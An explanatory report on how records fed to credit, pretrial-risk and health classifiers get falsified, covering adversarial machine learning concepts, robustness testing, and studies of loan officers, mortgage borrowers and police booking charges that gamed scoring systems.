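# Manipulated records in credit, criminal-justice and health classifiers: what is at stake and how robustness is tested and overseen

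## Tabular classifiers and what it means to manipulate their inputs

A tabular classifier is a model that reads one row of recorded facts about a person or case and returns a score or a decision. Banks use them to help decide who gets a loan, courts to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and hospitals to estimate which patients are ill or likely to become ill. People usually enter the facts in this row, which is called a tabular record. An applicant types in an income, a police officer codes an offence, or a clinician picks a diagnosis from a list, and any of them can enter something untrue. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on models that learn from data, look for such alterations that change a model's output.

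*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from German Credit, a public dataset of loan records. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) reports that the dataset holds 1,000 records with 20 fields each, and that 300 of them are labelled "bad". The applicant in the example is 64, rents a home, has an overdrawn account and a history of repaying credit when due, and wants 2,384 Deutschmarks for domestic appliances. The attack changes three numbers and leaves most of these details as they were.

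| Field | Original record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Duration (months) | 24 | 31.3 |
| Credit amount (DM) | 2,384 | 4,606 |
| Age (years) | 64 | 58.6 |
| Model's prediction | No default | Default |

He and colleagues call the changes minor yet realistic, but an applicant could make only some of them. The applicant can ask for a larger loan over a longer term, but this one is nearly twice the size, and the monthly repayment before interest rises from about 99 DM to about 147 DM. A model may therefore be correct to rate it as riskier. Nobody can become five years younger, and a bank that has seen an identity card has no reason to enter an age of 58.6. The direction of the change is also odd, because the applicant gains nothing from turning a favourable prediction into an unfavourable one. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* poses the more natural problem on the same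 data, in which an applicant in the "bad" class wants to be classified as good.

So the example shows that the model is sensitive to three numbers. Whether this sensitivity is also a vulnerability depends on the threat model, a statement of who might alter a record, which fields they can change, what they know and what they would gain.

### From a record to a decision

Before a record reaches a model, software turns it into features, the numbers that the model receives. The preprint of *TabAttackBench*, by He and colleagues, describes a common way of doing this. It fills a missing number with the median of its column and a missing category with the most frequent one. It splits each categorical field into several columns of zeros and ones, so that "housing: rent" becomes a one under "rent" and a zero under "own". It rescales each numeric column so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the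 largest becomes 1. In the preprint's version of COMPAS, a dataset built around an American tool for predicting reoffending, 16 fields become 58 columns. Lenders often add features of their own, such as the ratio of debt to income, and *TabularBench* (2024) points out that an attacker generally cannot see how lenders compute them.

Rescaling probably explains why the loan example could pass for a minor change. Suppose the loans in the data run from almost nothing to 18,000 DM. An extra 2,222 DM is then about an eighth of the scale, similar to a change of a few years in age or a few months in term, though before rescaling it is nearly double the loan. The 31.3-month term also seems to result from rescaling, because an attack that moves along a continuous scale need not stop at a whole month.

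The model then combines the features of a record x into a score f(x), usually between 0 and 1, and decides "yes" if f(x) > τ, where τ is the decision threshold. Research papers often set τ at 0.5, but real systems often do not. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) attacked a fraud detector. Because fraud is rare, the detector gave nearly every transaction a low risk score, and its operators flagged transactions at a threshold far below 0.5. The attack software used a threshold of 0.5. If the true threshold were 0.05, say, the software would count a transaction scored at 0.3 as a successful evasion even though the detector still flagged it. Cartella and colleagues had to build the real threshold into the attacks to get meaningful results.

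Several kinds of model do the scoring. A points-based scorecard gives points for each answer and compares the total with a cut-off. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum s through the curve 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which keeps the score between 0 and 1. For both, a reader can work out by hand what each field contributes. Boosted decision trees are harder to follow. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions ("is the term longer than 30 months?"), each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of hundreds of trees' outputs. The score moves in jumps, so a longer term may change nothing until it crosses a cut point. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. Its score mostly changes smoothly, which lets an attacker calculate the direction in which to push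 each feature. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is already trained on many other tables. The user supplies labelled example rows along with the new record, and the model uses them to classify the record.

Which kinds of classifier lenders use is only partly known. Slides hosted by GLC Europe, a conference organiser, associate traditional banks with scorecards and logistic regression, and newer online lenders with trees, combinations of models and neural networks. A spring 2024 survey in the European Banking Authority's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence found that most EU banks used regression, decision trees, language processing and neural networks, though the question was not about lending alone. The closest look comes from *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), which reports on workshops that the European Central Bank held with 13 banks. Those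 banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring and kept neural networks mainly for fraud detection. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample. The finding is still a problem for the research, because the four models attacked in *TabAttackBench* are a logistic regression and three neural networks, with no boosted trees. Attacks that depend on a smooth slope do not carry over to tree-based models, whose scores move in jumps.

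### What counts as manipulation

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion means altering a record that a trained model is about to classify, and poisoning means adding or changing training data. An applicant who overstates their income is attempting evasion, while a loan officer who marks defaulted loans as repaid, knowing that the bank will train its next model on those files, is poisoning that model. The timing is less clear for tabular foundation models, which receive their labelled examples together with the query. Tampering with those examples still counts as poisoning, because it corrupts what the model learns from and leaves the applicant's own record unchanged.

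An account of evasion must also distinguish falsifying a field from really changing one's situation. An applicant who earns 3,000 euros a month but states 4,000 makes the record false without changing the chance of repayment. If another applicant pays off a credit card before applying, the record changes and the score rightly improves, because the applicant has become a better risk. Some cases fall in between. If a relative's money sits in the applicant's savings account only for the week in which the bank looks at it, every figure is accurate but the bank is still misled.

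An adversarial example is usually defined as a record that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model's decision changes but the true answer does not. The overstated income and the temporary savings both qualify, and the repaid credit card does not. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, reject the condition about the true answer and count any feasible change that gets the attacker what he wants within his budget as a valid threat. This is sensible for their running example, a fraud detector, because a fraudster who changes the amount or the phone is still committing fraud. In lending it seems wrong. A bank that dropped the condition would have to count the repaid credit card as an attack, and might train its model to ignore behaviour it ought to reward. In the German Credit example, the attack counts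 as a success because the model departs from the label "no default". But that label belongs to a loan of 2,384 DM, and nobody knows how the applicant would have managed 4,606 DM, so the true answer may have changed too.

Ordinary mistakes differ from manipulation, even when they change a record in the same way. A clerk who types an age of 46 for a man of 64 alters the record as much as a forger would, but the clerk was not looking for a change that flips the decision. Typing errors are random and mostly have little effect, while an attacker searches until something works. In their preprint, He and colleagues add random noise to the records as a baseline for the deliberate attacks. A bank that has tested its model only against random noise has learned something about how the model handles clerical errors, but very little about how it handles fraud.

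Vassilev and colleagues therefore exclude inaccuracy from their field when no adversary is involved. A person affected by an inaccurate record may not care whether someone manipulated it, and poor records are common enough to deserve separate attention. Only a few of the 13 banks in the European Central Bank's workshops reported that they effectively applied data management standards in practice. Singh and colleagues call this critical because poor inputs lead to unreliable results.

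### Why tests made for images fit badly

Most methods for attacking classifiers began with pictures. One of the oldest, the fast gradient sign method, needs a single line:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

Here ℓ measures how wrong the model is about the true label y, and the gradient ∇ₓ ℓ gives the direction in which changing each input makes the model more wrong. The attack moves every input by the same small amount ε in that direction. In a photograph the inputs are pixels, and a small ε makes no visible difference. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a picture of a sleeping koala, which the model misclassifies after the attack. The paper also applies the method to the record of a patient whom a model is screening for diabetes, where the altered numbers are easy to see.

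A single ε suits images because pixels all measure the same thing, on a scale from 0 to 255. A transaction record, as Cartella and colleagues observe, may hold an email address, a surname and an amount of money, and no single step size suits all of them. Kireev and colleagues ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone is. Numerical distance is not a sensible way to measure the change of device.

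Some fields are also out of reach. An attacker can change any pixel in an image, but a loan applicant cannot edit the lender's own record of what they borrowed in the past. The fields that an attacker can change are called mutable features, and they depend on who the attacker is. A loan officer may be able to edit fields that an applicant cannot. In the 2024 paper, He and colleagues treat age and gender as immutable and mention loan approval as a case where an attack should not change them. By that standard, the age in the German Credit example should have stayed at 64. It could change because *TabAttackBench* scores attacks on only four of the seven properties in the earlier paper (how far the record moves, how many fields change, how unusual the result is, and how much the attack alters fields that normally vary little). It does not score the other three, which concern immutable fields,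 valid ranges and dependence between fields.

Features in a table often depend on one another. If a record holds both an age and an age group, changing one requires changing the other. Feature constraints, the rules that every valid record satisfies, can be hard to write as smooth functions, and *TabularBench* reports that standard gradient attacks are therefore ineffective at producing valid records. A tester who relies on these attacks may underestimate a model's robustness by counting wrong answers on records that no bank's software would accept, or overestimate it because the attack tried such records instead of plausible ones.

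Tests on image classifiers rely on the idea that the changes are imperceptible, and early work on tabular data tried to keep that idea. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) describes a hypothetical bank customer who wants to avoid changing the fields an expert would look at, such as income and age, so that the altered application stays credible. Cartella and colleagues likewise design their attacks to avoid changing the fields that human investigators check most often, and define an imperceptible attack as one that passes the fraud check unnoticed.

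Both versions assume that a person looks at the record, but ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the annex to the article by Singh and colleagues, reports that small retail loans are often automated, while AI models support human decisions in other credit scoring. Even when a loan officer reads the file, the comparison with the koala fails, because the officer sees only the altered application, whereas a reader of the 2024 paper sees the diabetes record before and after. A false income of 4,000 euros may be a third higher than the truth and still look ordinary, so the officer would need a payslip to detect it.

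Kireev and colleagues argue, more radically, that cost should replace resemblance as the main limit on an attacker. A fraudster who can get $2,000 past the detector is unlikely to hold back because $2,000 is noticeably more than $200. He will weigh what the attempt costs against what it brings in. For loans, this seems more accurate than any measure of visual likeness, but someone has to estimate the costs, and detection must be counted among them.

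### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and assurance

Developers usually quote a classifier's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test records that it classifies correctly. In the *TabAttackBench* preprint, a simple neural network reaches 97.4% on a breast cancer dataset, or three mistakes in 114 test records. On COMPAS, the four models range from 67% to 71%. Robust accuracy is the share of records that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them within an attack budget. This budget is the test's limit on how far or at what cost a record may change. If a model gets 94 of 100 records right and an attack then turns 50 of those answers wrong, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 44%.

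High clean accuracy does not guarantee useful accuracy under attack, because clean accuracy is averaged over records as they happened to arrive, while an attacker alters records to deceive the model. For example, two lenders could have models that were equally accurate on last year's applications, one relying on the savings that applicants declare and the other on repayment history that comes straight from a credit bureau. If most applicants declared their savings honestly last year, the declared figure would have predicted repayment well. But an applicant who learns what the first model rewards can defeat it by typing a larger number, whereas the second lender's applicants would have to corrupt the bureau's data. The two accuracy figures would not show this difference. In their preprint, He and colleagues use clean accuracy as an entry requirement. They reason that a model below about 60%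 may be so easily deceived without any attack that further testing is unnecessary.

Assurance is evidence, open to independent checking, that a system behaves acceptably in its intended use. A robust accuracy figure is not enough on its own to provide it. Much of what outsiders know about bank models also falls short of this standard. The ECB annex, for example, carries a notice that its contents are self-reported by the banks and are not a supervisory assessment. To check a robustness claim, an inspector needs at least the threat model, the list of fields the attack could alter, the budget, the decision threshold and the means to rerun the test. Without these details, an outsider told that a lender's model has a robust accuracy of 90% cannot tell whether the attack changed the applicant's stated income or used its whole budget on the applicant's age.

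## Who can alter a loan application record, and what happens when they do

A tester has to know where each field comes from to decide which fields an attack on a lending model may alter. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) describes how one large European bank rated applicants for consumer loans. The bank combined five sub-scores into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). One sub-score came from an outside credit bureau. The bank calculated the rest from personal details (such as age and sex), the customer's account, any earlier loans, and a financial statement of income, costs, assets and liabilities. The table sorts such fields by origin and adds a few that mortgage lenders use.

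| Origin of the field | Examples | Who can change it | Usual check | What a change gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's statement | Income, living costs, savings, debts, purpose of the loan | The applicant | Payslips and bank statements, if the lender asks for them | Approval, or a lower interest rate |
| Entry by a loan officer, broker or appraiser | The same figures as typed, the value of a house | Whoever enters the figure | Audits of a sample of files, often after the loan | A fee or bonus |
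| Credit bureau | Repayment history, existing loans, bureau score | The applicant, indirectly, through a false identity or a false dispute | Identity checks, the bureau's own procedures | A clean history |
| Lender's own files | Account activity, earlier loans | Very few people | The lender's ledgers | A better rating |
| Lender's calculation | Debt-to-income ratio, assets divided by liabilities | Nobody directly, but it moves with its inputs | Recalculation | The same as its inputs, sometimes magnified |

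A stated income can be false because the applicant lied or because the officer entered a different figure, and these cases need separate threat models. An applicant at a branch usually applies once and sees only the decision. The officer sees the rating, can re-enter the figures, and may earn a fee if the loan goes through. A test that lets an attacker query the model hundreds of times therefore represents a dishonest officer better than a dishonest applicant, unless the lender gives instant quotes online.

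It is also easier for an officer to understate debts or living costs, by leaving some out, than to overstate income or assets, which requires documents, as Berg and colleagues point out. At the bank they studied, the officer filed a salary certificate and a copy of the identity card with the loan agreement. Risk managers later inspected a random sample, but nobody checked each application before the bank granted the loan. In research on American mortgages, Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida cite studies of inflated house appraisals and of misreported second liens, which are additional loans secured on the same house.

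Credit bureau data are harder to manipulate than a savings figure the applicant types in, but people still do it. A fraudster can combine real and invented details into a synthetic identity, a person who does not exist, and build up a credit history in that name. In credit washing, a borrower persuades a bureau to delete accurate negative entries, typically by blaming them on fraud. TransUnion's *Auto Fraud Losses Higher Among Those in Traditionally Better Risk Tiers* reports that both practices hide the borrower's real risk and raise losses even in credit tiers that lenders have traditionally considered safer. A synthetic identity replaces the whole record, so a robustness test that alters a few fields of a real record would miss it.

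### Loan officers who entered the figures again

Berg and colleagues obtained 242,011 applications that 5,634 loan officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The system automatically rejected any application with a rating worse than a cut-off. Officers could not override it or add a personal judgement, but they could change the inputs and ask for a new rating. They did this often enough that the applications were scored 442,255 times, an average of 1.83 times each, and one was scored 69 times.

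An application for a €4,000 loan on 4 May 2009 shows what some of them were doing. The cut-off was then 11. The applicant's assets of €1,800 and monthly costs of €1,080 stayed the same throughout. The bank's financial score depended mainly on two ratios, which are calculated from the other numbers.

| Time | Monthly income (€) | Liabilities (€) | Assets ÷ liabilities | (Income − costs) ÷ liabilities | Rating | Result |
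|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | 1,900 | 23,000 | 7.8% | 3.6% | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:14 pm | 1,950 | 23,000 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 18.0% | 8.7% | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15 pm | 1,950 | 19,000 | 9.5% | 4.6% | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:16 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 18.0% | 8.7% | 11 | Loan accepted |

An officer correcting a typing mistake would have no reason to change €10,000 to €19,000 and back within 90 seconds. The example also shows that computed fields matter, because liabilities are the denominator of both ratios. A single false liabilities figure more than doubled both, while an extra €50 of income had almost no effect.

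The officers had a motive, because a bonus of up to 25% of salary depended on the volume and terms of their loans and not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan past the cut-off rating was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving its rating by one notch. In January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. This created a natural experiment, because a first rating of 12 passed in December and failed in January. The average number of trials rose from 1.93 to 2.76 for applicants who started at 12, fell from 3.23 to 2.73 for those who started at 15 and were now further from the cut-off, and barely changed for those who started at 11 or better.

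The officers mostly altered the information they could control. When an application failed at first, its financial score improved markedly by the last trial, while its bureau, account and loan scores barely changed. About one in six of these applications eventually passed.

Extra trials might reflect honest corrections, so Berg and colleagues looked at who defaulted within 12 months. At the new cut-off rating of 11, the default rate was 7.8% for loans with one or two trials and 10.1% for loans with three or more. At the old cut-off of 14, the rates were 7.1% and 12.1%. They found no clear difference at other ratings. Loans also defaulted more often when the application was re-entered quickly or when the debts or costs entered were reduced. Some of the gap could arise without lying, since an application that barely qualifies may be among the weakest with its rating. That explains little of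 the five-point gap at 14, because loans with few trials defaulted at about the same rate whether their rating was 13 or 14. The results are therefore strong evidence of manipulation, although they cannot show which entries were false.

### Borrowers who overstate what they have

Applicants also misreport information themselves. In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, Garmaise (2015) looked for signs of this in the assets that residential mortgage borrowers reported. If borrowers report truthfully, roughly as many should report assets just below a round number as just above it. In his data, significantly more reported assets just above. These borrowers were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, when the average delinquency rate was 20%. For applicants with unverified assets, the difference was over 40 points.

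The missing money can hardly explain such gaps, since someone with savings of $49,000 who claims $50,000 is only 2% poorer than the record suggests. More likely, the borrowers who exaggerated were already in trouble or had misreported other things too. People who know nothing about a lender's model also favor round numbers, so this is evidence of exaggeration in general, not of attempts to find a model's cut-off.

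*The Prevalence and Impact of Misstated Incomes on Mortgage Loan Applications* (Blackburn and Vermilyea, 2010) compares incomes on American mortgage applications with incomes that recent home buyers gave in a housing survey, where they had no loan to win. The difference between the two was fairly stable from 1995 to 2007, except around 2005 and 2006, when the incomes on applications rose. The size of the rise is consistent with the average application overstating income by almost 20%. Because the method compares groups, it cannot identify who inflated a figure.

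Some of the people inflating figures worked for lenders. Blackburn and Vermilyea quote an internal JPMorgan Chase memo on how to get the bank's underwriting software to approve loans that did not require proof of income. If the software did not approve a loan, the memo advised adding $500 to the stated income and trying again. According to CBS News' *Zippy*, the memo also recommended inflating assets and not mentioning gifts that borrowers were relying on. HousingWire's *It's always the weakest link* reports that Chase fired an employee who had sent the memo to brokers. The memo shows that staff knew how to get approvals by trial and error, but it does not show how many loans they obtained that way.

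The effect of these lies on defaults is less clear. Blackburn and Vermilyea found more delinquency in cities with more overstated income, but the link disappeared once they controlled for other differences between the cities. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, reached a different answer using data on individual loans from a national mortgage bank. Loans with little documentation went unpaid more often than fully documented ones. Part of this gap came from unobserved differences between borrowers, and they estimate that falsified income could explain about half of that part. City averages may be too coarse to show an effect that occurs in individual loans.

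### A default model that failed on true records

A model that predicts loan defaults can also go wrong when every entry in the record is true. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weaker credit) that lenders had sold to investors. They fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000, with inputs including the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the interest rate and the level of documentation. They then used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. For loans made in 2006, its prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low.

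Rajan and colleagues attribute this to a change in lenders' behaviour. A lender that keeps its loans has reason to collect soft information, meaning facts that are hard to document, such as whether the applicant is likely to lose their job. Investors who buy the loans cannot verify such facts and will not pay for them, so lenders who expected to sell stopped collecting them. Lenders might previously have rejected an applicant with a middling credit score and an insecure job. Later they approved that applicant, so borrowers with the same score became a riskier group.

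Falling house prices are a rival explanation for the model's errors. When Rajan and colleagues added price changes to the model and refitted it with newer loans each year, about half of the error remained. The model also underpredicted defaults on loans made between 2001 and 2004, when prices were still rising. When they predicted defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in loan sales, the average error was close to zero. The evidence suggests that lenders' incentives caused a substantial part of the error and that the economy caused some of the rest. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), describes the incentive more broadly: lenders gain by making loans that look good on the characteristics investors see, even if other facts suggest a worse borrower.

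Nobody altered a record or a training label, so this failure is neither evasion nor poisoning. A robustness test that changes fields within a set limit would not detect it. To detect it, a lender would have to compare predicted defaults with actual ones and watch for changes in how its staff select applicants.

### Recent figures on application fraud

Current fraud counts come mostly from industry bodies and rarely isolate lending. Members of Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service, recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). This was 6% more than in 2024 and the highest number for any year. The total includes hijacked accounts and customers who misuse their own accounts, as well as false applications. In January to June 2026, 59% of cases were linked to identity fraud, according to the service's update *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases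 linked to identity fraud*. Experian's *Application fraud trends*, which uses data that British lenders pool, is more relevant to lending. It attributes 71% of confirmed cases in 2025 to identity fraud and reports that first-party fraud, in which people apply under their own names with false details, rose in most traditional lending products.

TransUnion (2025) put US lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at more than $3.3 billion for the year ending 2024. Exposure means credit at risk, so actual losses may be much smaller. However, TransUnion cautions in its *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) that its estimates include only the types of credit it measured and that the true exposure may be larger. TransUnion and Experian also sell fraud-detection services, so an independent count would be useful. None of these figures shows how often a false record changed a model's decision, which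 people testing lending models would most like to know.

If the figures are a guide, a test limited to exaggerated incomes misses the most common kind of case, identity fraud. The income and repayment history may be accurate for the person named on the form, but the applicant is someone else, and only an identity check can reveal that.

### Who bears the cost

When loan officers manipulate records, the lender is the first to lose. In the published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues estimate that the officers' incentives cut the bank's return on equity (profit relative to the owners' capital) by 1.5 percentage points. They found that manipulation was widespread among officers and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year.

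A borrower who falsifies a record gains a loan or a lower rate, but also takes on a debt that the lender would have refused on the true figures. The delinquency rates in Garmaise's study suggest that these borrowers often fall behind on their payments. When a loan officer alters the record, the borrower may not know. The customer in the €4,000 example could have honestly stated debts of €23,000 and still received a loan that the bank's rules did not allow.

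Honest borrowers can also pay for manipulation, because lenders set prices for groups. Suppose a third of the loans rated 11 had gone through more than two trials. With the default rates above, the group's average would be about 8.6% instead of 7.8%, and a bank that set its interest rate to cover the average would charge everyone in the group for the difference. Similarly, if a lender assumes that everyone overstates their income by 20%, it treats an honest applicant who earns $4,000 a month as someone who earns about $3,330. Blackburn and Vermilyea mention that lenders may have taken such lies into account, which would have limited the extra defaults but passed part of the cost to people who told the truth. Garmaise found that adding cues of manipulation, such as round-number thresholds, to a risk model helped it find bad loans but also led it to misjudge some safe ones.

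Losses can spread beyond the lender when investors or regulators rely on the same models. Investors relied on default predictions when they bought subprime mortgages, and Rajan and colleagues warn that capital rules based on such models can fail for the same reason. It is unclear how much of the wider loss came from falsified records, since lenders also openly loosened their standards and house prices fell.

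### Whether this is a weakness of the model

A banker might reply that most of this is ordinary fraud and that nothing is wrong with the model. The bank's formula was probably right to treat a person with debts of €10,000 as a safer borrower than one with €23,000. A human underwriter given the same false figure would have made the same mistake, and checking the debts would have prevented it in both cases. This seems correct for a lie told once, and the lender should spend money on verification before retraining.

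An underwriter who saw the same customer's debts go from €23,000 to €10,000, then to €19,000 and back to €10,000, would ask why. The scoring system scored each trial without regard to the earlier ones. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial, and Berg and colleagues could reconstruct the others only because a rarely used risk-management system had archived them all. An officer who lies to a colleague has to guess how large a lie will work, and may overdo it. With a scoring system that has a fixed cut-off, the officer can raise a figure in steps and keep the smallest change that succeeds, which an auditor is less likely to notice. Researchers would call this a query attack, in which the attacker uses the model's answers to choose the next altered record.

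This kind of manipulation does not require machine learning. A written rule that refused anyone with debts above €15,000 would encourage the same trial and error, and in this case the bank's managers chose the cut-off. The officers' motive came from the bonus, not the cut-off, and they could already edit the fields. Machine learning does set the weight on each field, and a weight learned from honest records may be too high once officers start manipulating stated debts. The choice of fields matters as well. Officers ran about 4% fewer trials for existing customers, other things being equal, which Berg and colleagues attribute to the greater role of account activity in those customers' ratings. The difference is small, but it suggests that lenders can design models that make manipulation less rewarding.

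Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple statistical models, or no particular model. The European bank used a scorecard that added sub-scores together inside a logistic formula, and Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression. Garmaise, like Blackburn and Vermilyea, measured false reports without attacking a lender's model, and the accounts of Zippy do not explain how it worked. FedFin's *A Default Denouement*, a consultancy's summary of a study by staff at the FDIC, the American deposit insurer, reports that machine-learning models of mortgage default did even worse than standard ones as economic conditions, policy and borrowers changed. This finding is relevant to the kind of failure that Rajan and colleagues describe, but it provides little evidence about falsified records.

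There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone using an algorithm to compute false entries and submitting them to a lending model in operation. The loan officers searched by hand, as did the participants in a Kenyan experiment that paid people to game a score based on their phone use. Researchers do compute attacks against credit models, but they run them on datasets such as German Credit. Someone may still have tried it on a real lender without being noticed, because a bank that keeps only the last trial would have a record of one ordinary application, however many attempts came before it.

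## Who can alter a recidivism or pretrial risk record, and what happens when they do

Unlike loan applicants, people under arrest supply very few of the facts used to score them. Police officers choose the charge, court clerks keep the list of past convictions, and pretrial staff read both and enter the answers. A threat model for these scores should therefore start with officials, although some tools also use defendants' answers about their work, drug use or family.

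A pretrial score estimates whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest before the case ends, and helps a judge decide whether the defendant waits at home or in jail. A recidivism score estimates the chance of reoffending more generally. Probation services use recidivism scores, such as COMPAS in the United States and OxRec in the Netherlands, to plan supervision. The most detailed evidence about doubtful inputs comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. More than 40 American jurisdictions had adopted it by 2020.

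### How San Francisco turned a record into a recommendation

The PSA is a points-based scorecard. APPR, the project that publishes guidance on the tool, lists its nine factors in *How the PSA Works*: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, recent and older failures to appear in court, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Software uses these factors to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It also produces an on-or-off "violence flag" for a new violent arrest.

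A factor's weight differs between predictions. According to the *PSA Scoring Grids* from NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, a pending charge adds three points to the new-arrest score but only one to the missed-court score. A violent current offence adds two points towards the violence flag, or three if the person is under 21.

*The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) describes how San Francisco used these predictions in a pilot from mid-2016 to mid-2017. The four possible recommendations, from mildest to most severe, were release with court reminders, release with phone check-ins twice a week, "assertive case management" with four check-ins a week (at least two in person), and "release not recommended".

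Staff first checked whether the booking charge, the offence the police named when they brought the person to jail, was on a list of exclusions that included murder, robbery and felony domestic violence. The recommendation was automatically "release not recommended" if the charge was on the list, if another jurisdiction had extradited the person, or if the charge was violent and the violence flag was on. Otherwise staff looked up the two six-point scores in a matrix to get an initial recommendation. They raised it one level if the charge was on a second list, which included arson and misdemeanour domestic violence, or if the flag was on but the charge was not violent.

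The booking charge affects the recommendation but not the two six-point scores. For example, a defendant might score 2 on the risk of missing court and 3 on the risk of a new arrest, with the violence flag off.

| Booking charge | Rule that applies | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A charge on neither list | Matrix only | Release with court reminders |
| Misdemeanour stalking | Raise by one level | Release with phone check-ins |
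| Felony stalking | Exclusion | Release not recommended |

If an officer writes "felony" instead of "misdemeanour", the recommendation for this defendant changes from two phone calls a week to jail, even though the defendant's past and two scores are the same.

Lum and colleagues report that almost nobody oversees how officers choose booking charges. They give an example based on one author's work as a public defender, in which a person is arrested with one illegal gun. An officer could book that person for three guns or, in an extreme case, for murder. The district attorney should later discard inflated charges, but that review takes about 48 hours. Staff complete the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) within 24 hours, before that review is finished, so that low-risk people can go home quickly.

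Later versions of the PSA treat exclusions and increases as optional guidance and leave detention out of the matrix. San Francisco was still using the older version when Lum and colleagues wrote.

### Charges that did not end in a conviction

To find out how much the booking charge mattered, Lum and colleagues collected 2,450 scanned PSA forms that the San Francisco Public Defender's Office had saved for its clients. After removing duplicates and incomplete forms and linking the rest to court files, they had 1,916 records. They wrote code that applied the city's rules to the booking charges in the court files, and compared its output with the original forms. The final recommendation matched in 97.4% of cases. Most mismatches came from one cell of the matrix that required an extra judgement, and outside that cell 99.5% of cases matched. Staff had also disagreed about some charges, such as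 whether an imitation firearm counted as a weapon.

They then reran the code using only those charges from the same arrest that ended in a conviction. They compared the two runs for the 88.3% of cases in which the courts had settled every charge.

| Output | With booking charges | With conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exclusion | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Increase of one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
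| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Average recommendation (1 to 4) | 3.0 | 2.5 |

In 27.4% of the cases, the booking charges produced a harsher recommendation than the conviction charges would have. Black defendants received unsupported exclusions more often than others (24.5% against 18.1%), but the share with a harsher final recommendation was almost the same in both groups. More Black defendants were already at or near the top level before staff considered the charge, so an exclusion was less likely to make their recommendation harsher. Lum and colleagues warn that making a city's matrix more lenient could expose a racial gap that the old matrix had hidden.

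The 27.4% figure does not measure deliberate inflation, because the data contain nothing about officers' intentions. A charge can fail because a witness withdraws or the defendant pleads guilty to something else, and the officer may have chosen it honestly from what was known at the time. Some defendants pleaded guilty in another case as part of a joint deal, which made the original charges look unsupported. Excluding those defendants lowered the figures, though Lum and colleagues describe the overall result as the same.

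The study may also miss some inflated charges. Plea bargaining often starts from the booking charge, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty, so an inflated charge can become a conviction. The study would then count it as accurate. Lum and colleagues mention that an officer could book a more serious charge to get someone detained, which would be attempted evasion. They suggest watching for this by tracking the ratio of serious charges to similar lesser ones.

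The figure averages over the charges that officers actually booked, so it does not measure robustness either. A test that let an attacker choose any charge would not be useful, because the attacker could book everyone for murder and every recommendation would be "release not recommended". A more realistic test would allow only the charges that an officer could plausibly defend on the facts of the arrest, and someone who knows local charging practice would have to list those charges.

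### Staff who change the answers

The loan officers at the European bank re-entered figures until an application passed. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) reports a similar account from a pretrial officer, one of the staff who prepare risk scores for the court. When a defendant was close to the line between the two recommendations, this officer would "go back and play with it and change it" to see whether the answers on employment and drug abuse made a difference. They usually did not, but when they did, the officer sometimes kept the change if it seemed legitimate.

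Riley interviewed 74 people and visited eight jurisdictions. Twenty-six of the interviewees were supervisors and data analysts in 11 states. The other 48 worked in Virginia, mostly as pretrial officers or supervisors, though 16 were public defenders. Everyone in Virginia uses the same manual for the state's own tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, but two officers in the same agency defined employment differently. One counted a defendant as employed after 20 hours of work a week, whether or not the job was official. The other required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs, so only the first would record a defendant who worked 25 hours a week as employed.

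The question about a history of drug abuse was just as vague, since the manual mentions treatment "in the past" without saying how far back to look. The PSA doesn't use interviews, but some of its categories are vague too. A manager in a rural county told Riley that counties in her state computed PSA scores differently because the state agency had told them to use the software's fields however made most sense to them.

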